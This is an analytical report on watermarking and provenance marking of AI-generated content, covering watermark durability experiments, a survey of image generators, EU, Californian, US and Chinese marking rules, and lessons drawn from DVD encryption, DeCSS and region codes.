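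Both generators were research models that make images from a fixed list of categories. Wang and colleagues worked with Stable Diffusion 1.4, which takes written prompts, and tried three common kinds of customisation. Their detection rates below are for a false-positive rate of one in a million. SleeperMark is their own method, and AquaLoRA is an earlier one that marks every image through the diffusion model.

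| Change to the marked model | AquaLoRA | SleeperMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 99.9% |
| New drawing style, 200 steps | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| New drawing style, 2,000 steps | 0% | 99.2% |
| One particular subject (DreamBooth), 1,000 steps | 0.3% | 93.4% |
| Control by outlines (ControlNet), 20,000 steps | 0% | 95.5% |

The drawing-style figures are for the smallest of four sizes of low-rank fine-tuning, and the largest gave much the same result. SleeperMark's figures are far better than anything in the text experiments, but they measure detection of a mark that the model adds only when the prompt contains a secret phrase. A developer who suspects that a commercial service is running its model can send prompts with the phrase and check the returned images for the mark. Images from ordinary prompts carry no mark, so a newspaper or a social network cannot use this method to identify them.

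Other recent work also concentrates on ownership. *RoMa* (Xie, Min and colleagues, 2025) describes existing model watermarks as vulnerable to fine-tuning and proposes a sturdier one to protect a developer's intellectual property. *Cert-LAS* (2026) offers a certified ownership test, and its example images show that a marked copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4 can still learn new subjects and styles. Of the methods tested here, only those in the decoder both marked every image and withstood customisation.

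### How many systems mark their images

Rijsbosch and colleagues chose their fifty systems to reflect what the public was likely to use in early 2025. Ten came from companies that offer their own models, thirty were top results for "AI image generation" in Google Search and Apple's App Store, and ten were popular models and apps on Hugging Face. The researchers saved at least two images from each system, including one of a PhD student and one obvious fake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's.

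They counted a system as marking its output if they detected identifying metadata, an invisible watermark or a digital fingerprint, or if the provider's documentation described one of these. The totals below come from their results for each system.

| Type of system | Tested | With a machine-readable mark |
|---|---|---|
| Company using its own model | 10 | 8 |
| App or site that names the outside model it uses | 15 | 6 |
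| Model or app on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 |
| App or site that does not name its model | 15 | 3 |
| All | 50 | 19 (38%) |

The 38% figure overstates how many systems marked all their images, since five of the nineteen marked only some. Twelve used metadata, which social networks often strip from uploads. Only five of those twelve followed the signed-metadata standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Eight systems used an invisible watermark.

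Visible labels were rarer. Nine systems (18%) put one on the fake image, but five of them let the user avoid it, in some cases by paying. The other four make up Rijsbosch and colleagues' headline figure of 8% for deepfake labelling.

Marking was common when one company controlled both the model and the product. Of the 40 other systems, 11 marked their images. Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that large companies had their own reasons for marking. Many also run social networks or search engines, or train new models on material from the web, and don't want unlabelled synthetic images on their platforms or in their training data. Developers of small apps built on someone else's model don't have this incentive.

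The survey could have missed some marks, because the researchers found public detectors for only two kinds of invisible watermark. *AI Watermarking* (June 2026) describes the marking of output from commercial models as "limited but growing" and most common for images. This agrees with the survey's general picture, but the paper gives no percentage to compare with the 38%. The survey is also old, and the share among commercial services has probably risen since then, because European marking duties have applied since August 2026, according to *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026).

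Rijsbosch and colleagues also found that nearly all the systems that named an outside model used one from a few developers, chiefly Stability AI and Black Forest Labs. They argue that if those developers built durable watermarks into their weights, app makers would have to act to avoid marking images, whereas now they have to act to mark them. For the many operators who use models as downloaded, that change of default could matter more than how well the watermark resists determined attempts to remove it.

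### Where current models carry their marks

The main developers have not moved in that direction. Black Forest Labs (2025) released FLUX.2 in November 2025 and called its dev version the best open-weight image model available. In the instructions for the accompanying code, Black Forest Labs (2025) offers an optional invisible watermark and recommends that users add metadata such as C2PA's. Black Forest Labs (2026) applies provenance metadata to images from its hosted services, whereas its open-weight repositories link to C2PA for other developers to follow. Someone running a downloaded copy therefore has at least as much freedom as a Stable Diffusion user had in 2022, when the public code applied the watermark unless someone left it out.

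Mistral, a French company that also publishes open-weight models, announced a similar division in December 2026. It now adds an invisible watermark to text and images, and signed metadata to files that can hold it (Williams, *Mistral adds invisible watermarking and signed C2PA metadata*, 2026). Both are on by default in its Vibe app but off by default in Studio and the programming interface, which business customers use to build their own products. Vibe also marks the output of other companies' models, so the service must be adding the marks outside the weights. Someone who runs a downloaded Mistral model uses none of these services. However, Mistral has opened a public page for checking files, which removes one of the obstacles that Rijsbosch and colleagues met.

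Some new releases show no sign of a watermark. 凤凰网's *英伟达开放Nemotron-Labs-Image-30B-A3B权重，完整框架部分评测超GPT Image 2* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists what NVIDIA published with an open-weight image model on 25 November 2026: the weights, a component that converts images to and from tokens, the model definition and the code to run it. It mentions no watermark, though an unannounced one is possible. The model builds images from tokens and then decodes them, like the token-based generator in the DistSeal experiments, so a mark in its decoder should be feasible. That generator's decoder learned the mark less well than the diffusion system's, with 90.6% of bits correct after edits compared with 96.8%. Open video models are further behind, since Rebuffi and colleagues still list video as future work.

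Images can be watermarked even when the model runs on the user's own machine. *Microsoft Paint and Photos Embed Server-Issued GUIDs as Invisible Watermarks* (Li, 2026) examines the image features that Microsoft includes with some Windows computers. Paint generates the picture locally, but first sends the prompt to a Microsoft server for moderation. The server returns the approved prompt with a unique identifier, which Paint hides in the pixels of the finished image regardless of the user's setting for visible watermarks. Microsoft can do this because it controls the program, as the maker of a sealed DVD player controls the player. A company could build an equally strict program around an open-weight model, but it would mark only the images of people who chose to use it.

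## Marking rules for AI output and what they ask of open models

Marking laws mostly place duties on companies that control the program people use, as Microsoft controls Paint. Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text to ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, taking account of cost and the state of the art. The Act exempts standard editing aids, tools that do not substantially alter the user's material, and uses that the law authorises for fighting crime (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

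### Systems and models

Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from much of the Act, but the exemption does not cover systems that fall under Article 50. The Irish law firm William Fry describes open-source systems as "fully subject" to that article. A company that offers a chatbot or an image app therefore cannot avoid marking its output by publishing the code.

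The duty applies to systems, however, and a set of weights is only a model. Under a recital to the Act, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. Conventus Law, a legal publisher, reports that the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 make the same distinction, applying Article 50 to systems and Article 53's separate documentation duties to general-purpose models. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the guidelines encourage model providers to mark output at the model level even though Article 50 does not bind them.

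Suppose a developer in Paris publishes the weights of an image model, a company in Lisbon builds an illustration app on them, and a student in Vienna runs them at home. The company is a downstream provider, meaning it offers a product built on someone else's model, and it must mark the app's pictures. The developer has no such duty for the weights alone, but would have one for a public demonstration page. The student probably has none, because the Act exempts purely personal, non-professional use from the duties it places on users of AI systems.

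Article 50(2) therefore places the greatest burden on the businesses that were least likely to mark their output before it applied. In the early-2025 survey by Rijsbosch and colleagues, marking was much rarer among businesses that did not use their own image models.

### How the open-weight measure disappeared

The Act contains little technical detail, so the Commission asked independent experts to write a voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. The experts began work in November 2025 and drew on 187 written submissions for their first draft, which they published on 17 December.

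That draft, *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2025), proposed that any signatory supplying models to other companies would have to mark output at the model level. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that works with video, reproduces the text of a separate measure on open weights: developers releasing open-weight models "will implement structural marking techniques encoded in the weights during model training". In this report's terms, that is a weight-embedded watermark. The measure's stated purpose was to help companies building on the model meet their own obligations.

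Lawyers quickly noticed the measure. Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025) noted that it applied to open-weight models despite their exemptions elsewhere in the Act. The London law firm Slaughter and May observed that the draft imposed duties on models, although the Act's own marking duty concerns systems.

The Commission released the second draft on 5 March 2026 without the measure. In *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) also reduced the general duty to mark at the model level to something signatories "are encouraged" to do. They explained that they had made the parts of the first draft that went beyond the Act voluntary. They did not list those parts, but a duty on bare weights fits the description. The European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026) gives broader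 reasons for the revision, including a lower compliance burden and technically feasible measures.

The final text of 10 June kept the weaker wording.

| What the Code asked of signatories | December 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 (final) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark in the weights of open-weight models | Required | No such measure | No such measure |
| Marking at the model level by companies that supply models | Required | Encouraged | Encouraged |
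| Relying on a model developer's mark | Allowed if the mark complied | Allowed only if the developer had adhered to the Code | Allowed without that condition |

The change in the last row makes compliance easier for a downstream provider. Under the March draft, a signatory could not have relied on a watermark from a developer that had not signed the Code. Now it can, if the watermark meets the Code's requirements and the signatory accepts responsibility for the result.

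WITNESS asked the drafters to restore the open-weight measure and not to give way to "open-source community pushback". It said the objections mainly concerned technical feasibility and the limits of marks in weights. It accepted them as legitimate but thought they called for guidance on implementation, not for dropping the obligation. WITNESS proposed dividing responsibility for marking among three groups. Developers would mark base models during training, people who fine-tune models would preserve the mark where feasible, and hosting platforms would ensure that the models they distribute keep or gain a mark.

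The research on text models largely supports the objectors. Gloaguen and colleagues found that full fine-tuning on ordinary web text left most marked passages undetected, and the durability experiments all used fairly small models. Merge-adversarial training and OpenStamp, two of the methods that improved on those results, appeared only in July and August 2026. A developer of a trillion-parameter model could not have known in December 2025 whether its mark would last.

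The objection is weaker for image generators. Two years earlier, Stable Signature had introduced a way to mark an image decoder with little compute, and its mark survives the most popular kinds of customisation. The drafters could have kept a marking requirement for images and left marking voluntary for text, although the legal objection about models and systems would have remained.

WITNESS also argued that "imperfect friction is still friction," and that without the measure, disinformation groups using open weights would face none. But a determined group can choose an older model with no mark, so the measure would probably have done more to identify the output of people who use a model as downloaded.

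### What the final Code requires

The final text of the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues) uses "will" for measures that are mandatory for signatories and "encouraged" for those that are purely voluntary. Marking at the model level is "encouraged". The final text also describes model watermarking as a mark introduced while the system generates output, whereas the March draft expressly mentioned marks embedded during training. A developer could therefore follow the recommendation by supplying a generation-time watermark with its weights, and the operator could then leave the watermark out.

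Signatories to the Code must apply at least two marks, signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, to images, audio, video and "containerised" text (text in a file such as a PDF or a Word document). Free-form text, such as a chatbot's reply, needs only a watermark because it cannot carry metadata. Logs and fingerprints, which let a provider check whether its system produced a given item, may supplement these marks but cannot replace them. Products that keep their output inside a closed, mainly instructive environment need only one mark.

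Signatories do not have to watermark very short text, but they must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens, even though detection is less reliable near that length than in very long text. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), Bontcheva, who teaches text analytics at the University of Sheffield, told the news site Euractiv that the drafters had discussed the threshold with major providers. Critics had argued that altering a model's word choices must make its writing worse, and she replied that quality suffers only in very short texts.

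Her answer is plausible for a watermark that a company adds while running its own model, but less certain for one in the weights. In experiments by Xue and colleagues, a distilled watermark strong enough for the student model to reproduce well also made the text less fluent. An open-weight developer may therefore have to accept a larger loss of fluency than a company running a closed model.

The guidelines that the Commission adopted in July narrow the duty further. The law firm Stephenson Harwood reports that they exclude captions, translations, source code and other short or functional outputs, except when the AI is public or consumer-facing. That exception may explain why OpenAI decided to mark code as well as text, as *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code* (Bonk, 2026) reported in October.

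Signatories must keep their private signing keys confidential, except where the setting does not permit it, "for example in a local deployment scenario". This exception suits downloadable models, because developers cannot safely ship a private key with them. The metadata still needs a signature, but a signature made with an exposed key is weak evidence. A newspaper checking a photograph would need to know whether the key came from a company's server or from software on someone's laptop.

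Signatories' terms of use or system documentation must prohibit people from deliberately removing or tampering with metadata marks. For models under free and open-source licences, a notice in the documentation is enough, without any change to the licence. The March draft had asked developers to alert users to a "requirement" covering all marks, but the final text calls it a "best practice" and covers only metadata. An open-weight developer can so satisfy the Code with a sentence in the model's documentation that creates no contractual duty and does not mention watermarks. The drafters acknowledge that nobody can guarantee compliance further down the chain.

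**Removal tools.** Signatories to the Code also promise not to supply or advertise tools whose purpose is to circumvent the marks. This resembles the ban on circumvention tools in American copyright law, but it binds only the companies that sign, not independent programmers or other websites. The corresponding measure in the March draft did not include this promise.

**Detection.** Each signatory must offer a free way to check whether its system produced an item. Signatories may do this by publishing a specification, distributing software or running an online service. Those with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for unusually heavy use, but must always give free access to regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups.

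For watermarks in free-form text, a signatory may restrict the detector to verified experts such as these, because its results may mislead the public. The restriction must end once better detectors become standard. Some watermarks in weights would be awkward to check under these rules, because the detectors for GaussMark and OpenStamp need to run the model itself. A developer could not easily distribute them as the light, portable software that the Code recommends, and would probably have to offer detection as a service and pay for the computation.

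A signatory that replaces its detector must ensure that the new one still recognises old marks. If the signatory closes down without a replacement, it must hand its detector to the authorities. This matters more for open weights than for a hosted service, because people can keep running a downloaded model after its developer has gone out of business.

**Interoperable detection.** By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together. They can adopt a common way to query one another's detectors, mark each item with a public "signpost" that shows which detector to use, build a shared detector or use a comparable solution.

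Without such an arrangement, false positives would accumulate across detectors. If a teacher ran an essay through 20 detectors, each with a 1% false-positive rate and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. A signpost would reduce this chance by directing the teacher to a single detector. A common query system would reduce it only if it also adjusted the thresholds.

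### What the Code leaves unmeasured

The Code sets no minimum detection rate or maximum false-positive rate. Signatories must demonstrate low error rates on varied samples, but they may use their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist. National authorities review the results. Two companies could therefore comply with the same measure using watermarks of very different quality.

The robustness requirement covers changes to content, such as compression, cropping, paraphrasing and translation, as well as deliberate attacks on the marks. It does not mention fine-tuning or merging, so it does not address durability. A developer could show that its watermark survives every listed change to a picture or passage without testing whether it survives changes to the model.

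If the company in Lisbon fine-tunes the Paris model, it must, as the downstream provider, test the marks in its own product before launch and regularly afterwards. Stephenson Harwood notes that under the guidelines a company may use the upstream developer's mark but must still show that it is adequate. If fine-tuning has weakened the inherited mark, the company can add a watermark after generating each picture. This works well for a business that wants to comply, which may be why the drafters felt able to drop the open-weight measure, but it does not reach the student in Vienna.

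The Code also does not provide a reliable way to identify AI content that was never marked. According to Cooley, the December draft suggested that detectors for general-purpose models should also recognise unmarked synthetic content. The final text makes such forensic detection optional, and its drafters judged the available methods too immature to meet the Act's quality requirements. For now, unmarked output from an open-weight model can pass through every detector the Code requires without being flagged.

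### Dates, fines and signatories

The marking duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) explains that an amending law, the AI Omnibus, gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. Since that date, an image app launched in 2024 has had the same duty as one launched this autumn. The weights it runs on may still carry no mark, but its operator must mark the output.

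Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Jarovsky explains that the lower figure applies to small and medium-sized companies. A large company with a turnover of €2 billion could owe up to €60 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €4 million could owe up to €120,000. Authorities have had four months to act against new systems and only days against older ones. Jarovsky's account of 2 December describes the possible fines but reports none that an authority has imposed.

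Companies can meet the legal duty without signing the Code. The American law firm Paul Weiss points out that they must then justify their own methods to the authorities, and Tech Policy Press expects them to face closer scrutiny. The European Commission promises in *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) that enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they adhere to the Code. Signing does not prove that a company has met the legal duty.

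By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the section for providers, according to the list kept by the European Commission (2026). They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, and several companies that release open weights, including Meta, Mistral and Black Forest Labs. Moonshot AI and Amazon, the makers of Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo, are not on the list, nor are NVIDIA, Stability AI or Hugging Face. Their absence does not exempt any system they offer in Europe, but they have not promised to follow the Code's specific measures.

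A signature from an open-weight developer is also hard to interpret. The Code lets a company sign as the provider of a system, a model or a marking tool, but the Commission's list of signatories gives only names. Meta's signature could cover its chatbot, its downloadable models or both. Mistral and Black Forest Labs mark output through their hosted services, which suggests that their compliance depends more on those services than on their weights.

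Several signatories acted soon after the duty began. *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the change on 12 August. Anthropic's announcement, as Uuk summarises it, refers to watermarked text from future Claude models and states that the mark cannot identify a person or a conversation. OpenAI announced its text and code watermark for output generated in the EU. A company can choose where to apply a watermark because it runs the sampler and can vary its settings by country. A weight file is the same everywhere, so a developer that embeds a watermark in it to satisfy European rules does so for every user worldwide.

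### Licences and hosting sites in California

California's SB 942, the AI Transparency Act of 2024, applies to companies whose generative systems are publicly accessible in the state and have more than a million monthly visitors or users in total. It covers images, video and audio but not text. A covered company must offer a free detection tool, give users the option of a visible label, and embed in the content a hidden disclosure that identifies the company, the system and the time of creation. AB 853, signed in October 2025, moved the starting date from January to 2 August 2026, the day the European duty began.

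SB 942 also makes a covered company require its licensees, by contract, to keep the system capable of making the disclosures. If the company learns that a licensee has modified the system so that it can no longer make them, the company must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. The penalty for a covered company is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. Public lawyers can seek a court order against a licensee and recovery of their legal costs.

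This arrangement suits a commercial licence between two companies that know each other, but it fits open weights badly. A developer rarely knows who has downloaded its model, and even more rarely knows what they have done to it. Some open-source licences are expressly irrevocable, so a developer using one would have to change the licence terms before it could comply. Even after revocation, the licensee still has a working copy. Continued use becomes a legal violation, which may deter a business but matters little to an anonymous user. It is also unclear how the threshold of a million users applies to people running private copies that send nothing back to the developer.

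From 1 January 2027, AB 853 also prohibits sites that offer the weights or source code of generative systems for download from knowingly making available a system that does not place the required disclosures. WITNESS proposed a similar role for hosting platforms in Europe. Most open-weight releases pass through such sites, including Hugging Face.

The word "knowingly" probably spares a host from testing every upload, but a complaint about a particular model could give the host the knowledge that triggers the duty. The status of a model with an optional watermark, such as FLUX.2, is also uncertain, since the download may contain marking code that the user never runs. If hosts read the rule strictly, developers of image models would have a commercial reason to build marking into their decoders, so that images are marked by default. A strict reading could also push unmarked models to smaller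 sites or to hosts outside California's jurisdiction.

The same law requires large online platforms, also from January 2027, to check the content they distribute for standard provenance data and not to knowingly strip it. Metadata was the most common kind of mark in the image survey, so detecting and preserving it could make existing marks more useful without any advance in watermarking. This would not help with content that has no metadata.

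### The federal COPIED Act

The United States has no federal equivalent in force. In April 2025 a bipartisan group of senators reintroduced the COPIED Act, which would direct a federal agency to develop provenance standards. The bill would also require companies offering generative tools to let users attach provenance information. It would prohibit knowingly removing or altering that information in support of an unfair or deceptive practice, and restrict training AI on marked works without consent.

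The bill gives users the option of attaching information but does not require every output to carry it. For open weights, this would leave the choice with the person running the model, who already has it. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### China's bans on removing labels

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, combine visible labels for readers with hidden labels in file metadata. A hidden label states that the content is synthetic and gives the service provider's name or code and a reference number for the item. The measures encourage but do not require providers to add digital watermarks. Platforms that distribute content must check for hidden labels and tell readers when they find one. If a platform finds no label but detects other signs of AI generation, it must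 mark the item as suspected synthetic content. App stores must ask developers whether their apps generate content and check their labelling materials.

A user can ask a provider for content without the visible label. The provider may agree if it has made the user's own labelling duties clear in an agreement, and it must keep a record of the request for at least six months. Investigators can consult this record, but it exists only where a company handles the request.

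China's rules go further than the European Code on removal. They forbid any organisation or person from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding a label, or from providing tools or services that help others do so. The Code's promise about removal tools binds the 103 organisations that chose to make it, whereas the ban applies to everyone under Chinese jurisdiction. The word "maliciously" allows ordinary editing but also gives officials considerable discretion.

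Even so, the ban on removing labels covers only labels that already exist. The duty to add them falls on companies that provide services to the public in China, so publishing a set of weights does not appear to trigger it. A Chinese developer may label everything its own app produces while the same model, running on a server in another country, produces unlabeled content. The ban does not apply in that case because nobody has removed a label.

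## DVD encryption and region codes

Film studios in the 1990s could not supervise people watching films at home, so they set out to control DVD player manufacturers through rules. Lawmakers who want AI output marked also rely on rules for companies.

### The licence behind the player

The studios encrypted nearly all their DVDs with the Content Scramble System (CSS), which the electronics companies Matsushita and Toshiba presented to them in 1996. A player needs secret keys to decrypt a disc, and a manufacturer could get those keys lawfully only by signing a licence. Matsushita and Toshiba issued the licences at first, then handed the work to the DVD Copy Control Association (DVD CCA), a not-for-profit body. According to *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* (2000), a Southern District of New York judgment in an early lawsuit over DVD copying, manufacturers paid no royalty, only a fee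 of one million yen (then about $9,200) for each category of membership. The studios wanted every manufacturer to sign, so it made sense to keep the price low.

In return, manufacturers accepted detailed limits on what they could build. CITP's *Inside the DVD Procedural Specifications*, a blog post from Princeton University's technology policy centre, describes 48 pages of rules, most of them prohibitions. A player could not show a film through an analogue output at a higher resolution than the disc's own, even if the film's publisher allowed it. It could not have a digital output that allowed copying of protected films. It also had to enforce region codes, the DVD's form of region lock.

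The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, could establish no technical connection between region codes and encryption from public information, and concluded that only the licence tied them together (*Post-Hearing Comments of the Electronic Frontier Foundation*, 2003). The studios had the keys that every manufacturer needed, and used them to obtain features that no manufacturer would have chosen to build.

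The terms were hardest on people who write and use free software. A licensed software player had to keep its workings hidden from anyone examining it with widely available programming tools. CITP thought no program could fully comply, and a free program could not hide its workings at all, because anyone may read its source code. DVD CCA's *Frequently Asked Questions and Answers* points out that companies making products for Linux, the main free operating system, could apply for a licence like anyone else, and names one that was selling a player. Linux users could therefore buy a licensed player, but volunteers could not lawfully obtain the keys to write their own.

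### DeCSS

The studios began selling DVDs in early 1997. In late September 1999 Jon Johansen, a fifteen-year-old Norwegian, and two people he knew only online produced DeCSS, a program that decrypted DVDs so that people could copy the films or play them on unlicensed equipment. Johansen posted it on his website. The studios' trade association learned of it in October and sent letters to sites that offered it, some of which took it down. The hacker magazine *2600* put up a copy in November. When a court ordered the magazine to stop in January 2000, it removed the program but kept adding links to other sites that claimed to have it, and by July it had nearly 500 links.

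Johansen testified that he wanted to watch DVDs on a Linux computer. The court was sceptical because DeCSS ran only on Windows, though he explained that Linux could not yet read the DVD file system. Norwegian courts acquitted him in 2003. Whatever his motive, the licence had given law-abiding Linux users a reason to want a program like DeCSS, which worked just as well for copying.

The studios could not repair the damage by issuing new keys. More than 4,000 films were already out on DVD in the United States, and the data on a pressed disc cannot be changed. More than five million American households owned players, most of which had no way to receive new keys, so discs using a different system would not have worked in them. CSS allowed the licensor to leave one manufacturer's key off future discs, but that would have penalised everyone who owned that manufacturer's players, and it was pointless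 once the whole method was public. The judge compared the release of DeCSS to printing a bank vault's combination in a national newspaper, but added that a bank could change its combination far more easily than the studios could change CSS.

The effect on the film business is less clear. At trial, the studios conceded that they had no direct evidence that any particular person had decrypted a film with DeCSS and sent it over the internet. One of their investigators had downloaded between five and ten films that came from DVDs, and their expert had swapped one film for another with a stranger, which took about six hours. For a few years, slow connections limited copying more than the encryption did.

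People also kept buying DVDs. The DVD CCA later counted more than 80,000 encrypted titles. The DVD market therefore survived the failure of the encryption meant to protect it, though sales figures alone cannot show how much more the studios would have earned without DeCSS.

### Keys that could be revoked

The companies behind the next generation of discs tried to correct the main weakness of CSS. The Advanced Access Content System (AACS), which protected Blu-ray and its short-lived rival HD DVD from 2006, let the licensor revoke the keys of a compromised player. Each disc carries a table of encrypted values, which a player combines with its own keys to calculate the key for the film. To revoke a player, the licensor changes the table on future discs so that the player's keys no longer produce the film's key, while other players still work. Discs already sold keep the old table, so revocation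 protects only new releases.

Within a year of AACS's release, at the end of December 2006, a program for decrypting HD DVD films appeared online. In February 2007 someone published a key that worked for the high-definition discs then on sale. The licensing body sent legal notices to websites that displayed the key. When the news site Digg removed posts containing it, users reposted it so many times on 1 May that the site stopped deleting it.

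Meanwhile, the licensor had revoked the keys of some PC software players. In April 2007, people using affected versions of the popular program WinDVD had to install an update to keep watching high-definition discs. The first discs with the new key table went on sale in late May, and a key that opened them was also public within about a week.

Revocation worked as designed in that the old key did not open the new discs and owners of other players noticed nothing. But the licensor took months to replace a key, and others published the next one very quickly. Revocation also immediately burdened WinDVD's paying customers, who had done nothing wrong.

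Camera makers now face a similar problem with signed metadata. On 27 August 2025 Nikon released software that added an authenticity service to its Z6III camera, which signs a record of each photograph's origin under the C2PA standard (Nikon, 2025). The signature relies on a certificate, a digital document that authenticates the signing key. Eight days later Nikon confirmed a fault that let the camera sign images it should not have signed. It suspended the service and said it would revoke every certificate issued so far, as reported in Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*.

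Revoking all the certificates casts doubt on honest photographs as well as any fraudulent ones. Revocation also works only if the software that checks a photograph looks up whether its certificate is still valid, and Nikon does not control all of that software. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) makes this point in its title. AACS had an advantage because every new disc delivered the revocation directly to the player.

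Even so, Nikon was in a stronger position than an open-weight model's developer would be. It makes the camera, writes its software and could email the customers who had registered for the service. An open-weight developer whose signing key leaked could revoke the certificate but could not contact most of the people running its model.

### Region codes

The DVD system divided the world into six main regions. The United States and Canada were Region 1. Europe shared Region 2 with Japan and South Africa, and Australia shared Region 4 with New Zealand, the Pacific and Latin America. A disc lists the regions where it may play, and a licensed player checks the list against its own region setting. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) saw "no geographic logic" in the map.

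The DVD CCA justifies region codes by the fact that films are released at different times in different countries. A film might open in American cinemas in December and in Tokyo several months later, when the American DVD was almost ready. Without region codes, Japanese viewers could buy the DVD instead of a cinema ticket, so the studio would have to hold back the DVD everywhere until the last cinema run had ended.

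The codes also made it easier to charge different prices in different countries. Suppose a million people in a rich country would pay $20 for a film and a million in a poor country would pay $5. A studio that keeps the two markets apart earns $25 million in sales. If discs move freely, it has to choose one price. Charging $20 brings in $20 million and charging $5 brings in $10 million, so it charges $20 and nobody in the poor country buys the film. In this example the codes benefit both the studio and the poorer buyers. But a studio can also use them to charge more in a country with less competition, as the ACCC suspected was happening in Australia.

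Region codes were meant to control release dates and prices, but they also affected people who moved or travelled between regions. A family that moved from Manchester to Melbourne could not play its British discs on an Australian player, or Australian discs on the player it had brought from Britain. Travellers had the same problem with films they bought on holiday, as did immigrants with films from home that nobody sold in their new country. Computer drives made from 2000 onwards were slightly more flexible because the owner could change the region five times, though a student who watched discs from two regions could use up those changes in a week. After the fifth change, the drive kept the last setting unless the manufacturer reset it.

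None of these people had broken copyright law by buying the disc. The ACCC explained that Australian shops could not import DVD films for resale, but anyone could order them from overseas for personal use. American discs were popular because they offered more titles and extra features. The region code therefore stopped people from doing something the law allowed.

Buyers wanted players that ignored region codes, and businesses supplied them. According to EFF, most multi-region players were licensed models altered after they left the factory. Some manufacturers also seem to have breached the licence by building players that could handle several regions. The DVD CCA says it takes immediate action through the manufacturer when it learns of a product that lets users disable the protections. Such action did not reach the shops that altered players or the people who bought them. In the ACCC's *Submission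 to Digital Agenda Review* (2003), the regulator said it knew of no action by studios or manufacturers against the practice.

To counter multi-region players, the studios began adding an extra check to some Region 1 discs in October 2000. The discs would not play if the check detected such a player. This affected only people with multi-region players, many of whom had bought the disc legally. It did not affect decrypted copies, which play on a computer without a region check.

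### Regulators and *Stevens v Sony*

In March 2001 Australia's competition regulator, the ACCC, warned that region codes might breach competition law and said it was investigating (Webster 2001, *Australian IT*). It asked the studios' Australian subsidiaries how they used the codes and set their prices. The European Commission opened a similar inquiry about a month later, according to the trade site CDRinfo. Neither investigation forced the studios to give up region codes.

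The ACCC had more influence in a case about games. Sony divided the world into three regions for its PlayStation console. Each game disc carried an access code that ordinary copying equipment could not reproduce, and the console would not play a disc without the code for its own region. The same check therefore blocked both pirated copies and genuine games from other regions. In 2001 Eddy Stevens sold chips that let consoles play both, as well as some pirated games. Sony sued him under Australia's new anti-circumvention law.

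Stevens had no lawyer at the trial, so the ACCC asked to take part as a friend of the court. The judge accepted that Stevens had sold pirated games but ruled that the chips were legal, a result the ACCC welcomed in *Game over for Sony PlayStation*. Sony won an appeal in July 2003, and Stevens took the case to Australia's highest court.

Australian law protected only a measure designed "to prevent or inhibit the infringement of copyright". Sony argued that its access code inhibited infringement because people have little reason to make copies that they cannot play. All six judges who heard the case in the High Court of Australia, *Stevens v Kabushiki Kaisha Sony Computer Entertainment* (2005), rejected this argument. According to the main judgment, the infringement happens when someone copies the disc, whereas Sony's code took effect only when someone tried to play the copy. Sony's broader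 reading would also have protected locks that blocked lawful acts, such as playing a game in Australia that was bought in the United States. Because breaking the law could mean up to five years in prison, the judges preferred the narrower reading.

Justice Kirby added that Sony's reading would let the company enforce its own division of the world market and charge different prices in each part. He gave the example of someone who bought a game in Japan or the United States and could not play it on an Australian console.

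The ACCC had already argued that the regional part of the code had nothing to do with piracy, because a single worldwide code would have blocked copied discs just as well. Sony had attributed the regions to differences between television standards, but Japan and the United States used the same standard and were in different regions.

*Stevens v Sony* interpreted the wording of one statute, and a trade agreement with the United States already required Australia to strengthen its law. Parliament did so in 2006, broadening protection for access controls but excluding region locks on films and games to the extent that they block genuine copies bought abroad. New Zealand made a similar choice in its copyright reform of April 2008, which, according to Boing Boing (2008), bans circumvention tools but does not cover measures such as region coding.

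Companies in both countries could still sell region-locked players and discs, but they could no longer use anti-circumvention law against people who unlocked them to play genuine imports. Sony hurt its own interests by putting an unpopular trade restriction into the same mechanism as its defence against piracy. Lawmakers who want to protect provenance marks could learn from this. If a mark also carried a user's identity or enforced a developer's commercial terms, people with no wish to deceive anyone would have a reason to remove it, and courts would have a reason to hesitate before protecting it.

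### The retreat from region locks

Companies later abandoned most region locks without any court order. Sony's PlayStation 3, released in 2006, played nearly all games from any region. Microsoft planned regional restrictions for the Xbox One but dropped them in June 2013 after customers complained. Nintendo kept its lock until it released the Switch in 2017. Blu-ray cut the DVD's six main regions to three, and many studios sold discs that played in all three. Ultra HD Blu-ray, introduced in 2016, has no region codes.

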